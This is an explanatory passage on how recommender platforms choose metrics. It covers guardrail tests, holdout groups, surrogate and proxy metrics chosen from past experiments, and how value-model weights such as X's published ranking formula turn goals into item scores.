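In one of Spotify's examples, a team tries to increase the minutes of music people play, with podcast minutes as a guardrail so that the music does not simply displace podcasts. Suppose the team will accept a loss of up to 0.5% in podcast minutes. These invented results show how the conditions work:

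| Estimated change in podcast minutes | Plausible range | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1% | −0.4% to +0.2% | Passes |
| −0.1% | −0.9% to +0.7% | Fails, because the loss could exceed 0.5% |
| −0.3% | −0.45% to −0.15% | Fails, because the loss is within the margin but statistically significant |

The first two estimates are the same, but the second comes from a smaller test. A guardrail thus puts the burden of proof on the team proposing the change, and the team cannot pass it by collecting too little data to detect the harm.

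Adding guardrails increases the chance of rejecting a harmless change. If such a change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it has only about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of passing them all. Schultzberg and colleagues bring the chance of a correct launch back to 80% by dividing the permitted 20% risk of a miss among the ten guardrails and the success metric. A harmless change must then have about a 98% chance of passing each guardrail, which requires more than twice as many users.

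Satisfaction can serve only as a loose guardrail. With 33,000 answers per group, the margin has to be about one percentage point, or harmless changes will often fail. A change that truly lowered satisfaction by half a point would then pass about 40% of the time. Ten such changes that each passed and launched would together lower satisfaction by five points.

### Holdout groups

Companies keep a random group of users on an older version of the product to catch losses that build up in this way. Spotify often releases a successful change to 90% of users and keeps the other 10% on the old version for several weeks, so that it can measure retention at, say, six weeks. A cumulative holdout withholds a whole series of launches rather than a single change. Cunningham and colleagues report that companies use such comparisons to set goals for teams, usually over six to twelve months.

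Adding up the results of the separate tests would be a poor substitute. Changes can interact, and teams tend to launch the ones that had lucky results, so the sum is likely to be too high.

A cumulative holdout also makes satisfaction surveys much more useful. Suppose a team launches twenty changes that each raise satisfaction by 0.1 percentage points. The team would need 3.3 million answers per group to detect the effect of one change. If the effects add up, it can detect the combined gain of two points with about 8,200 answers per group. It will then know that its year's work made users more satisfied, but not which changes were responsible.

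Long holdouts occasionally overturn an early result. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some quality signals from the ranking, including those that demoted clickbait. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. The experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted consider such reversals rare, but acknowledge there is little systematic evidence, partly because few companies run long experiments.

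A holdout can be hard to interpret because the product keeps changing. After a year, the difference between the groups reflects every launch in that time, from the year-old to the week-old. Engineers must also maintain the old version, and the users who have it miss out on improvements. *SQR* (2018), a guide to experiments at LinkedIn, says that most long-term holdouts end without anyone learning anything. It recommends them mainly where users need time to discover or adapt to a feature, or where the company is about to include a large gain in its financial forecasts.

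### Finding out what went wrong

A company cannot tell from a fall in average satisfaction which videos caused it, or whether videos caused it at all. An average can also hide a loss to a small group of users. Companies therefore ask further questions. Google asks people to describe what frustrates them, and researchers sort hundreds of the replies by hand. In one case, people using a Google product in a particular language were much less satisfied than other users, and an investigation found many faults in that version of the interface.

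Platforms can also ask people about specific experiences. Meta's TRIPS survey asked whether they had encountered problems such as bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past seven days. Cunningham and colleagues found that, unlike general satisfaction, reports of this kind often change measurably when the ranking changes. In a 2020 experiment, for example, Instagram found that recent changes had made the bullying people reported less severe, but no less common.

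YouTube has asked users what was wrong with their homepage that day, and one of the possible answers was "too many 'clickbait' videos". When a user picks that answer, engineers know what kind of video to look for, but they still have to work out which ones the user meant.

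## Choosing a fast proxy from past experiments

Retention responds too slowly for most tests, so companies look for a faster metric that predicts the long-term effect. Medical researchers have a similar problem. They can count an AIDS patient's CD4 white blood cells long before they learn whether a drug prolongs life. Statisticians use the term "surrogate" for an early outcome that stands in for a later one.

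### When an early outcome can replace a late one

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate is valid only if, among people with the same surrogate value, the true outcome does not depend on whether they received the treatment. Suppose the surrogate for six-month retention is the number of days a subscriber watched something in the first two weeks. Subscribers who watched on nine days must then be as likely to stay for six months under the new ranking as under the old one. This requires the new ranking to affect retention only through the number of days watched. If it also made people trust the service less, without changing how often they watched at first, the surrogate would not reflect that harm.

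A single metric seldom captures every way in which a change affects retention. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang therefore combine several early metrics into a surrogate index, which is a prediction of the long-term outcome. They first circulated the method in 2016, and Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, call it the modern standard. An analyst follows three steps:

1. Take past users whose long-term outcome is already known, and fit a model that predicts it from their early metrics and their earlier characteristics.
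2. Run a short test, and use the model to predict the long-term outcome of every user in it.
3. Subtract the control group's average prediction from the treatment group's.

If *μ*(*S*, *X*) is the predicted outcome for a user with early metrics *S* and earlier characteristics *X*, the estimated long-term effect is:

Average of *μ*(*S*, *X*) in the treatment group − average of *μ*(*S*, *X*) in the control group

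*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the three assumptions behind this estimate. First, the test must assign users to groups independently of their prospects, which randomisation ensures. Second, Prentice's condition, known as surrogacy, must hold for the early metrics and characteristics together. Third, comparability requires that the same metrics and characteristics imply the same long-term outcome in the old records as in the new test.

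Surrogacy is doubtful for a permanent change to a ranking, because the new ranking keeps affecting users after the test ends. Comparability can fail when the season or the type of product change differs. Sigerson and colleagues warn that an index learned from tests of notifications could be very misleading in a test of ranking. Schultzberg, at Spotify, warns that the relationship between the proxy and the outcome may also break down once teams target the proxy.

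### The surrogate paradox

A surrogate can mislead even if the treatment affects the outcome only through it. In *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023) describe a streaming service where subscribers with more free time watch more and are also less likely to cancel. Estimates from historical data therefore exaggerate how much an extra hour of viewing improves retention.

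Prentice's condition fails here even if a new ranking affects retention only through viewing. Suppose the new ranking makes everyone watch two more hours a month. Someone who watches ten hours with the new ranking would have watched eight with the old one. This person probably has less free time than someone who watches ten hours with the old ranking, and so is more likely to cancel.

Sometimes the prediction even has the wrong sign, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. Bibaut and colleagues suggest that this could happen if a change greatly increased viewing among people who were unlikely to cancel anyway, and slightly reduced it among people who were close to cancelling. These invented figures show such a case, with half the subscribers in each group:

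| Subscribers | Hours per month, old ranking | Hours per month, new ranking | Retention, old ranking | Retention, new ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of free time | 20 | 24 | 98% | 98% |
| Little free time | 5 | 4 | 70% | 66% |
| All | 12.5 | 14 | 84% | 82% |

The new ranking raises viewing, and people who watch more are more likely to stay, yet retention falls. Under the old ranking, heavy viewers watched 15 hours more than light viewers and their retention was 28 points higher, or about 1.87 points per hour. An analyst who applied that rate to the extra 1.5 hours would predict a gain of 2.8 points, but retention falls by two points. Analysing the two groups separately would avoid the mistake, but a streaming service has no record of its subscribers' free time.

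Mistakes like this do occur. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment on the music service Pandora. Researchers compared its results with estimates from observational data and found that the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

### How the surrogate index has performed

*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tested a surrogate index on 1,098 test groups from Netflix experiments with personalisation algorithms. The index used the first 14 days of a metric to predict its average over 63 days. The predicted and measured effects led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

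That figure is less impressive than it looks. An analyst who always reported "no significant effect" would have been right about 79% of the time, because that share of the 63-day results was not significant. The 63-day average also includes the 14 days used for the prediction.

The results for launches are more informative. Of the changes Netflix would have launched based on the index, 79% also had a significant positive effect after 63 days. These launches would have included 65% of all the changes that had such an effect, and none that turned out to be significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues argue that missing a third of the good changes is acceptable, because a company that tests for two weeks instead of two months can run up to four times as many tests and needs only about 53% more to make up for the loss. This assumes that the additional ideas are as good as the original ones.

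*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) covers a longer period. After the first month, estimates from a surrogate index were indistinguishable from estimates based on 18 months of actual revenue. But targeting customers by their revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing policy.

Yet the experts Sigerson and colleagues consulted often found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early effect on the north-star metric itself. They were also sceptical of elaborate indices, because managers want to know why a number moved. But when the north-star metric is retention, the early effect is often too small for a test to detect. The team then needs a different metric, and has to decide how much faithfulness to the north star to give up for more precision.

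### Learning from experiments instead of users

Free time distorts a surrogate index because the index relies on differences between users. A company that has finished many tests can compare the tests instead, using each test's effects on the proxy and the north-star metric. Since random assignment gives each test's groups about the same average free time, free time can't create a systematic link between these effects. Sigerson and colleagues report that experts prefer this approach where possible, although few companies have enough long tests for it.

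Hartog and colleagues applied the idea to 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. To predict a new test's effect on day 55 from its first 20 days, they find past tests with similar early effects and fit a regression only to those. The treatment effects were generally steadier than the metrics themselves, since daily swings in a metric such as orders occur in both the treatment and control groups. The method predicted better than versions of the surrogate index that used the same aggregated data. It also needs only daily averages, which an analyst can process in minutes, while user records can take hours or days.

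In *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023) distinguish the true effect of a change, which nobody can observe, from the effect that a test estimates. The estimate is noisy because chance puts slightly different people in the two groups. A team bases its decision on the estimated effect on the proxy, but it wants to improve the north-star metric. The researchers therefore define the quality of a proxy as the correlation, across many tests, between the estimated effect on the proxy and the true long-term effect on the north-star metric.

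Let *N* be the true long-term effect, *P* the true effect on the proxy and *e* the noise, so that the estimated effect is *P* + *e*. The noise is unrelated to *N*, so it doesn't change the covariance with *N*. But it does increase the variance of the estimates, from Var(*P*) to Var(*P*) + Var(*e*). A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations, which gives:

Quality = corr(*N*, *P* + *e*) = corr(*N*, *P*) / √(1 + Var(*e*)/Var(*P*))

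The numerator measures how closely the proxy tracks the goal. The denominator increases with the noise and decreases if product changes tend to move the proxy a lot.

Suppose a team can use either return visits or clicks as its proxy. The true effect on each has a variance of 1, and its correlation with the long-term effect is 0.9 for return visits and 0.5 for clicks. In an ordinary test, the noise variance is 4 for return visits and 0.25 for clicks. With 16 times as many users, both noise variances are 16 times smaller. If the effects are normally distributed with mean zero, the chance that a proxy with quality *ρ* points in the wrong direction is 1/2 − arcsin(*ρ*)/π.

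| Test | Proxy | Noise variance | Quality | Chance of the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Return visits | 4 | 0.9/√5 = 0.40 | 37% |
| Ordinary | Clicks | 0.25 | 0.5/√1.25 = 0.45 | 35% |
| 16 times the users | Return visits | 0.25 | 0.9/√1.25 = 0.80 | 20% |
| 16 times the users | Clicks | 0.016 | 0.5/√1.016 = 0.50 | 33% |

Clicks are the better proxy in the ordinary test, even though they track the goal much less closely than return visits do. Return visits become the better proxy once the test has about 1.4 times the original number of users, and they are far better in the larger test. A company that runs tests of different sizes may therefore need different proxies for them.

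### Removing the noise that two metrics share

To apply the formula, a team has to know how closely the true effects correlate. It can't simply correlate the estimated effects from past tests, because chance can move two metrics together. If more enthusiastic users happen to land in the treatment group, clicks and retention will both look better there, even if the change did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues note that if an analyst randomly reshuffles the users of past tests, so that no real treatment effects remain, the estimated "effects" on different metrics are still strongly related.

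Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate the problem with artificial data. The true effects on a proxy and on the long-term outcome correlate at only 0.2, while the noise in the estimates has twice the variance and correlates at 0.7. The estimated effects then correlate at (0.2 + 2 × 0.7)/(1 + 2), or 0.53, which makes the proxy look much better than it is. Running more tests of the same size makes this estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 0.2.

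The covariance of the estimated effects is the covariance of the true effects plus that of the noise. Analysts can measure the noise from the differences between users within each test. Tripuraneni and colleagues fit a model to all the past tests together to separate the covariance of the true effects from that of the noise.

Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024) at Netflix subtract the noise covariance directly in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*. They examined 96 treatment-control comparisons. When they cut each experiment to one million users, a short-term metric appeared to predict about 50% more long-term change than with 15 million. Subtracting the noise covariance reduced the bias by about 63% in the median case.

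Shared noise can reverse the sign of a correlation as well as exaggerate it. People who click more may also be more likely to buy something, which makes the noise in the two metrics positively correlated. But changes that make items more like clickbait can raise clicks and reduce purchases, in which case the true effects are negatively correlated. In small experiments, the noise can outweigh the true effects and make clicks look like a good proxy for purchases.

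### Weighting proxies like a portfolio

A team can also combine several proxies. Tripuraneni and colleagues choose the weights as an investor might choose shares, by seeking the highest return for a given amount of risk. A proxy's "return" is the covariance of its true effect with the true long-term effect, and its "risk" is the variation in its estimated effects, including the noise. If *r* is the list of returns, *Λ* the covariance matrix of the true effects on the proxies and *Ξ* that of the noise, they choose the weights *w* that maximise:

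*w*ᵀ*r* / √(*w*ᵀ(*Λ* + *Ξ*)*w*)

The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. If none would fall below zero, the solution is proportional to (*Λ* + *Ξ*)⁻¹*r*.

Suppose that in the earlier example the true effects on return visits and clicks correlate with each other at 0.45, and that their noise is unrelated. The best combinations are then:

| Test | Weight on return visits | Weight on clicks | Quality of the combination |
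|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30% | 70% | 0.55 |
| 16 times the users | 76% | 24% | 0.83 |

The combination is clearly better than either proxy alone in the ordinary test, but little better than return visits alone in the larger one. A proxy that nearly duplicates another also adds little, just as an investor gains little by adding a share that rises and falls with one they already own.

Tripuraneni and colleagues tried the method on 307 tests of an industrial recommender, each with about one million to 100 million users. They combined three proxies that specialists had selected and evaluated the weights on held-out tests. The combination had a quality of 0.302, compared with 0.279 for an earlier method with fixed weights and 0.258 for the best single proxy.

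The improvement is real but small, and 0.302 is still low. If the model is right, a proxy of that quality points in the wrong direction in about 40% of tests. Many of those tests have effects close to zero, though, and a team that launches only after a significant result will make fewer mistakes. The method also assumes that future tests will resemble past ones, which is less likely when a company tries something radically new.

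### Sensitivity against fidelity

The quality formula combines fidelity and precision into one number. *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics* (Zito, Greaves and colleagues, 2025) keeps them separate, so that a team can see how much of one it gives up for the other. The paper measures a metric's sensitivity by how often the metric changes significantly in past experiments, and its fidelity by how well the early effects on it correlate with the measured long-term effects on the north-star metric.

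One study compared 70 metrics in more than 300 experiments on a large recommender, where the north-star metric was daily active users. The more sensitive metrics tended to be less faithful. The early figure for daily active users was the most faithful and the least sensitive.

A weighted combination of metrics is Pareto optimal if no other combination improves sensitivity or fidelity without worsening the other. Zito and colleagues find such combinations by dividing the range of sensitivity into 14 intervals and searching each one for the weights that give the highest correlation. The team then chooses among the results, partly based on its knowledge of the product.

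They tested one of these proxies on more than 500 experiments from the following six months. The proxy changed significantly 8.5 times as often as the early figure for daily active users. When the long-term effect on daily active users was significant, the proxy detected it 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for the early figure. The proxy and long-term daily active users never moved significantly in opposite directions, although Zito and colleagues have seen them do so in under 1% of experiments in other analyses.

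However, most of the proxy's significant results can't be confirmed in this way. The proxy gave 8.5 significant results for every one on the early figure. Since the early figure detected 40% of the experiments with a significant long-term effect, there were at most 2.5 such experiments for each of its significant results. The proxy detected 72% of these, or at most 1.8. At least three quarters of the proxy's significant results therefore came from experiments in which daily active users showed no significant long-term change. In those experiments, a significant positive result on the proxy did go with a slight increase in daily active users on average. This suggests that the proxy is useful over many launches, but a team can't tell from the average which launches were mistakes.

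Zito and colleagues recommend checking the proxy with a long-term holdout that covers every launch based on it. They refit the weights every five or six months. They also advise teams to try larger, longer or better-targeted tests first, because these might make a proxy unnecessary.

### Using the proxy and the north star together

Tests often measure the north-star metric too imprecisely to settle the decision. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) proposes a weighted average of the estimated effects on the proxy and the north-star metric, with more weight on the north-star metric in larger tests.

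Chou applied this to a Netflix programme that aims to increase plays and uses clicks as a proxy. In 15 tests with 50 treatment groups, about 60% of the groups had a significant effect on clicks and about 25% on plays. The best weights depended on the size of the test:

| Users per group | Weight on clicks | Weight on plays |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 2 million | 100% | 0% |
| 5 million | 52% | 48% |
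| 25 million | about 10% | about 90% |

Chou estimates that deciding by clicks alone would produce more plays than deciding by plays alone, even with 25 million users per group, because the effects on plays are so noisy. Deciding by the blend would produce the most plays.

Relying on a proxy alone can become riskier as tests get larger. In Chou's simulations, a team that looked only at the proxy launched more changes with no effect on the north-star metric when it had more users to test on. With enough data, a test can detect a tiny effect on clicks even if it leads to no additional plays. Chou concludes that a company with an excellent proxy should run many small tests, and one with a poor proxy should run fewer, larger ones.

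A company can also judge a proxy by what would have happened if it had used the proxy for all its past decisions, rather than by how well the proxy correlates with the goal. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (Chou, Gray and colleagues, 2025) adds up the effects on the north-star metric of every change that a given rule would have launched.

The authors split the users of each test into several parts to keep lucky results from inflating the total. They use the rule to pick a winner with data from all parts but one, measure the winner's effect in the remaining part, and repeat this for each part. In a review of 123 Netflix tests, they estimated that a new rule would increase the cumulative gain by 33%, and Netflix adopted it.

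### Looking for the users whom a proxy misjudges

A proxy can work on average but fail for some users. More watch time might mean that new users will stay but heavy users are getting tired of the service. *PROXIMA* (Amudala, 2026) offers a score that takes this into account. Sixty percent of the score is the correlation between the effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Another 20% is the share of tests in which the two effects have the same sign. The last 20% depends on "fragility", which is how often the proxy's effect within a group of users has the opposite sign to the overall long-term effect.

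Amudala reports that, across 80 simulated tests, decisions based on the best proxies matched decisions based on the long-term outcome 98.4% of the time. Fifty of the tests were random slices of a single advertising trial, and the other 30 came from a dataset of 7,176 users of a short-video platform. The best proxies supported launching in all 80 tests, and the long-term outcome supported it in 79. Always launching would have done just as well, so the result doesn't show that the score can help a team tell good changes from bad ones. Choosing the proxy by correlation alone led to the same decisions.

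Fragility was 13% in the advertising data and 68% in the video data. Amudala attributes the difference to variation between light and heavy viewers. But chance can reverse the sign in a small group, and the calculation doesn't correct for this. Checking how a proxy behaves in different groups is still sensible. A company with many real experiments could test the idea properly.

### A proxy for a proxy

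All of these methods take the north-star metric as given. Chou describes it as a direct measure of business success, such as customer retention. For someone who wants a feed to be worth people's time, though, retention is itself a proxy. *Optimizing things* (2014), a blog post subtitled "everything is a proxy for a proxy for a proxy", made this point about recommenders. In its example, a film recommender's new model predicts star ratings more accurately but does badly with users. The team turns to A/B tests that track daily users and retention, and then has to ask what might happen if it optimises those metrics too hard.

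Even if a proxy correlates with retention and retention correlates with the true objective, the proxy may not correlate with the true objective. Suppose that, across experiments, effects on a proxy correlate at 0.8 with effects on retention, which in turn correlate at 0.5 with effects on what users would call time well spent. The correlation between effects on the proxy and effects on time well spent could then be anything from −0.12 to 0.92. More experiments would give a company a better estimate of the 0.8, but to estimate the 0.5, it would also have to ask users what they thought of their time.

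## How a goal becomes a score for each item

A ranker can't wait for a satisfaction survey or for the user to come back next month. A value model therefore scores each item by the responses that the ranker predicts:

Score(user, item) = Σ weight × predicted probability or amount of each response

*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) gives an example of a scoring formula from leaked TikTok documents. The formula had four terms: the probabilities that the user would play, like and comment on a video, and the expected playing time.

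### Three videos and two sets of weights

Suppose the invented video service adopts a value model and has three candidates for one user. Its models make these predictions:

| Video | Minutes watched | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle repair lesson | 4 | 20% | 1% |
| Celebrity quarrels | 11 | 5% | 4% |
| Political shouting match | 6 | 6% | 15% |

Under the first set of weights, a minute is worth 1 point, a like 10 and a comment 20. Under the second, a minute is worth 0.2, a like 20 and a comment 5. The lesson's score under the first set is therefore 4 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.01 × 20 = 6.2.

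| Video | Score with first weights | Rank | Score with second weights | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle repair lesson | 6.2 | 3 | 4.85 | 1 |
| Celebrity quarrels | 12.3 | 1 | 3.4 | 2 |
| Political shouting match | 9.6 | 2 | 3.15 | 3 |

The lesson moves from last place to first even though the predictions are the same. If the service instead kept the first weights but raised the comment weight from 20 to 45, the shouting match would come first.

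Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, because doubling all of them leaves the order unchanged. A large weight has little effect if the prediction barely differs between candidates. If every video had a 4% chance of a comment, no weight on comments could change the order.

### Setting weights by judgement and experiment

Employees usually choose the weights, using A/B tests, surveys and their own judgement. They might start by giving more weight to responses that take more effort. At the workshop behind Cunningham and colleagues' review, participants generally found these responses more valuable for retention. For example, they ranked a long comment above a short one. They also mentioned bookmarking an item and following its creator as strong signals.

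The team can then test different weights and keep those that do best on its platform-level metrics. But a formula with ten weights and three possible values for each has 59,049 combinations, and the full formula often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments. Tests of retention have to be large and long, so a platform can try only a few combinations. Estimates from ordinary user records are more precise, but hidden differences between users distort them, as free time did in the streaming example. Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to estimate the weights that maximise retention.

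### Inferring value from behaviour

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) tried to replace hand-picked weights with an estimate from data. They treated value as a hidden variable *V*, which is 1 if the user values an item and 0 if not. Their objective is the probability that *V* = 1, given everything the user did with the item. A recommender can learn to predict this probability for new items.

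Behavioural records alone can't reveal how much a user values an item, so the designer has to choose an anchor, one behaviour whose relation to value they are willing to assume. Researchers studying Twitter notifications that recommended tweets chose the "See less often" button as their anchor, assuming that nobody presses it on a notification they value. They warned against using likes as an anchor because people also like tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

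A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the anchor helps to interpret a reply:

1. **Find the share of clicks on unvalued notifications.** Twitter had sent some notifications at random. The researchers assumed that users valued none of these, and half of those that an algorithm chose. Suppose people click 2% of the random notifications and 5% of the algorithm's. The unvalued half of the algorithm's notifications then supplies one of those five percentage points, or a fifth of the clicks.
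2. **Find how often people reject an unvalued notification after clicking it.** Suppose people press "See less often" after 0.4% of all clicks. Since all these presses come from the unvalued fifth, the rate within that fifth is 2%.
3. **Compare people who also reply.** If only 0.2% of them press the button, about a tenth did not value the notification, because 0.2 is a tenth of 2. A click followed by a reply therefore indicates a 90% chance of value.

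The last step assumes that, once a user has clicked, whether they press the button depends on value and not on whether they replied.

A fuller model fitted to three days of Twitter data estimated the chance of value at 65% after a click, 77% after watching a video, 84% after following a link and 93% after a reply. It also took combinations of behaviour into account. A long stay in the app indicated a 91% chance of value if the user had opened the notification from the phone's home screen, but only 64% if they had clicked it while already using the app. A simple weighted sum can't make this distinction without an extra term for the combination.

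However, the results depended heavily on the model's structure. An earlier version did not account for people often clicking a notification before rejecting it. It estimated a 32% chance that a clicked notification was valuable, below the starting assumption of 50%. The researchers corrected the model because such results made no sense, so the plausibility of the corrected results is only weak evidence that the model measures value. They suggested comparing the estimates with survey answers but did not report such a comparison.

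The figure for replies is particularly doubtful. If someone replies angrily and never presses the button, the model scores that reply the same as one from someone who valued the tweet. The 2026 study of X found that replies hardly matched people's stated values.

### Value, manipulation and noise

Milli, Pierson and Garg keep the weighted sum and ask how to choose its weights. They compare behaviours on three criteria:

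- **Value-faithfulness** is how much more likely users are to respond in this way to an item they value more on reflection.
- **Strategy-robustness** is how costly it is for producers to manufacture the response, for example with a misleading title.
- **Noise** is the variance in the model's predictions of the response, which tends to be larger for rare behaviours.

In their model, two producers compete for the top position, and the user is better off if the more valuable item wins. If the errors in the predictions are independent and normally distributed, the best weight for the user is proportional to:

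Value-faithfulness / variance of the prediction

Suppose the bookmark prediction averages 3 units higher for the better item and has a variance of 9, while the click prediction averages 1 unit higher and has a variance of 1. Bookmarks are more faithful, but the best weights are 3/9 for bookmarks and 1/1 for clicks, so clicks get three times as much weight. The better item then scores higher 84% of the time. With weights based on faithfulness alone, 3 for bookmarks and 1 for clicks, it scores higher only 78% of the time.

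In this model, the best weights for users don't depend on strategy-robustness, which is how hard a behaviour is to manipulate. Manipulation is equally hard for both producers, so they put the same effort into attracting responses and neither gains an advantage. They both waste this effort, so they are better off when the weights favour behaviours that are hard to manipulate. The result for users is unlikely to hold if a clickbait publisher can manipulate responses more easily than an honest one, and it fails if the producers' effort improves the items.

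The researchers tested the formula on links that people shared on Facebook in 2017. They compared it with weights based on faithfulness alone and with Facebook's own weights at the time, which counted each emoji reaction as five likes. They used the "love" reaction as the standard of value and measured the faithfulness of every other reaction by its correlation with "love". The formula's weights produced the most value by this definition, and also put less misinformation and more links from high-quality sites at the top.

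The improvements in accuracy and site quality are more informative than the gain in "value", because the researchers measured them independently of the reactions. But this was a simulation with one ranking for everyone. No users saw the new order, and no publishers could adapt to it.

### The formula X published

X published its current weights in August 2026 (Hutchinson, *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*, 13 August 2026). TechCrunch reported that the update made the public code 10 to 15 times larger (quoted in Slashdot, *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*).

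The ranker makes about sixty predictions for each post and multiplies each by a weight, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code. The table combines some of the weights, as listed by Foreground Digital (2026), in *X published the real rules of reach*, with invented predictions for one user and one post:

| Response | Weight | Invented prediction | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|
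| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.0200 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 0.0250 |
| Follow the author | 4 | 0.05% | 0.0020 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.4% | 0.0040 |
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 0.0200 |
| Time spent on the post | 0.004 per second | 8 seconds | 0.0320 |
| Block the author | −31.2 | 0.01% | −0.0031 |
| Choose "not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.0216 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 | 0.01% | −0.0059 |
| Report the post | −234 | 0.002% | −0.0047 |
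| **Total** | | | **0.0677** |

The weight for copying a link is 40 times the weight for a like, which Social Media Today described as copying a link being worth 40 times as much. In this example, though, the two responses contribute equally to the score, because the like is 40 times as likely. According to a comment in the code, the weights depend on how common an action is as well as how much X values it.

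Some readers also concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, since 234/0.5 is 468. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out that the formula uses the chance that this particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has already received.

X then multiplies the total by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by 0.625 if a higher-ranked post in the same batch comes from the same author. With both adjustments, the example post's score would fall from 0.068 to 0.032. X ranks posts whose negative terms outweigh the positive ones below all the others, and a later step spreads out posts that are too similar.

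Raising a single weight can change a score a lot. In one documented case, X raises the weight on replies from 5 to 20 for an author's original posts if the viewer and author follow each other. This would more than double the score in the example, to 0.143. A post the viewer was unlikely to reply to would gain much less.

The weight on a reply is now 10 times that on a like, down from 27 times in the code that Twitter published in 2023. The drop may not mean that X cares less about replies, because the prediction model has changed and people may reply more or less often than before. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that companies also adjust their weights frequently. Outsiders can't confirm that X runs the published version.

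### Why engagement counts depend on placement and reach

The ranker's predictions depend on records of past engagement. *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) explains that the best predictors are often how frequently this user engaged with similar items and how frequently other users engaged with this one. Raw counts would be misleading because they depend on how often an item is shown. A video with 20,000 likes from a million views has a like rate of 2%, while one with 600 likes from 10,000 views has a rate of 6%.

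Even the rates depend on placement, since people are more likely to notice an item at the top of a feed. A simple model separates the two effects:

Click rate = chance that the user notices the position × chance of a click once they notice the item

Suppose users notice the first position 80% of the time and the tenth 20% of the time. Video A, shown first, gets clicks 8% of the time, and video B, shown tenth, gets clicks 4% of the time. Dividing each click rate by the chance that users notice the video gives 10% for A and 20% for B, so B is twice as appealing. A ranker trained on the uncorrected rates would keep A at the top, where it would keep getting more clicks.

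To estimate how much position affects clicks, a platform can randomly swap items in a small share of feeds and compare clicks on the same items in different positions. The swaps make the feed slightly worse for some users. YouTube included a correction for position in the ranker it described in 2019.

Rates also depend on who sees the item. If the system shows a cycling video mostly to cyclists, their like rate will overstate its appeal to everyone else. A new post may not have been seen by anyone yet, so X can move one little-seen post from a small account up to about fifteenth place.

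This selection can create a false relationship between engagement and quality. Suppose a platform has equal numbers of four kinds of post, combining high or low engagement with high or low quality, so that engagement and quality are unrelated. If the ranker hides only the posts that are low on both, half of the highly engaging posts shown to users are high quality, while all of the less engaging ones are. An analyst who looked only at the posts shown would wrongly conclude that engaging posts tend to be lower quality across the platform.

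### Engagement, quality and retention

Cunningham and colleagues examined whether engagement is nevertheless a good basis for ranking. They kept public evidence, including leaked documents, apart from what the 18 participants in their workshop reported:

| Conclusion | Public evidence | Workshop testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking by predicted engagement increases time spent and retention | In 2020, mostly chronological feeds reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months | Several platforms saw lower time spent and retention in chronological feeds, lasting months or years |
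| Quality signals often increase retention | In the Facebook test described earlier, removing quality signals reduced activity in the long run | Participants generally believed this of many quality measures |
| Engaging content is often of lower quality | A 2019 Facebook analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to be of low quality | Many participants had found this, especially for political and health content |
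| Content that engages a varied audience tends to be better | A 2020 Facebook study found this for comments that appealed across political lines | Several platforms had built measures of this kind and commonly saw the same pattern |

The public evidence for the first conclusion is about time spent, so the claim about retention is supported mainly by testimony. Cunningham says daily active users usually increase by 1% to 9%, but notes that Facebook did not report the effect on daily active users for its chronological experiments.

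The feeds in these experiments also differed in more than whether they ranked by engagement or recency. The ranked feeds included quality signals and many other terms, while the chronological ones usually kept some quality filters. The ranked feed's quality signals may explain why Facebook's chronological feed raised the share of views going to untrustworthy sources by 70%, even though engaging content is often of lower quality.

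The third conclusion is less certain than you might expect from the number of examples. Cunningham notes that the 2019 document doesn't make clear whether Facebook analysed all available posts or only those users saw, so selection may have produced some of the relationship. A real relationship is also plausible, because a headline can attract a click before the reader can tell whether the story is true, which gives an advantage to publishers willing to invent things.

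YouTube provides further evidence that using quality signals can increase engagement over time. When it ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks. After three months, it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. But such reversals are probably rare, so a company can't assume that an early loss of engagement will turn into a gain.

The 2025 and 2026 studies of Twitter and X found gaps between the engagement ranking and what users said they wanted or valued, but neither showed that a different ranking would increase retention.

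Some researchers are building feeds whose objectives users can influence directly. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the team that studied values on X has made a browser extension that reorders posts by the user's stated values. Epstein warns that the extension could produce feeds that only echo people's tastes. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, introduce MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky. Users can see how the feed works and change it.

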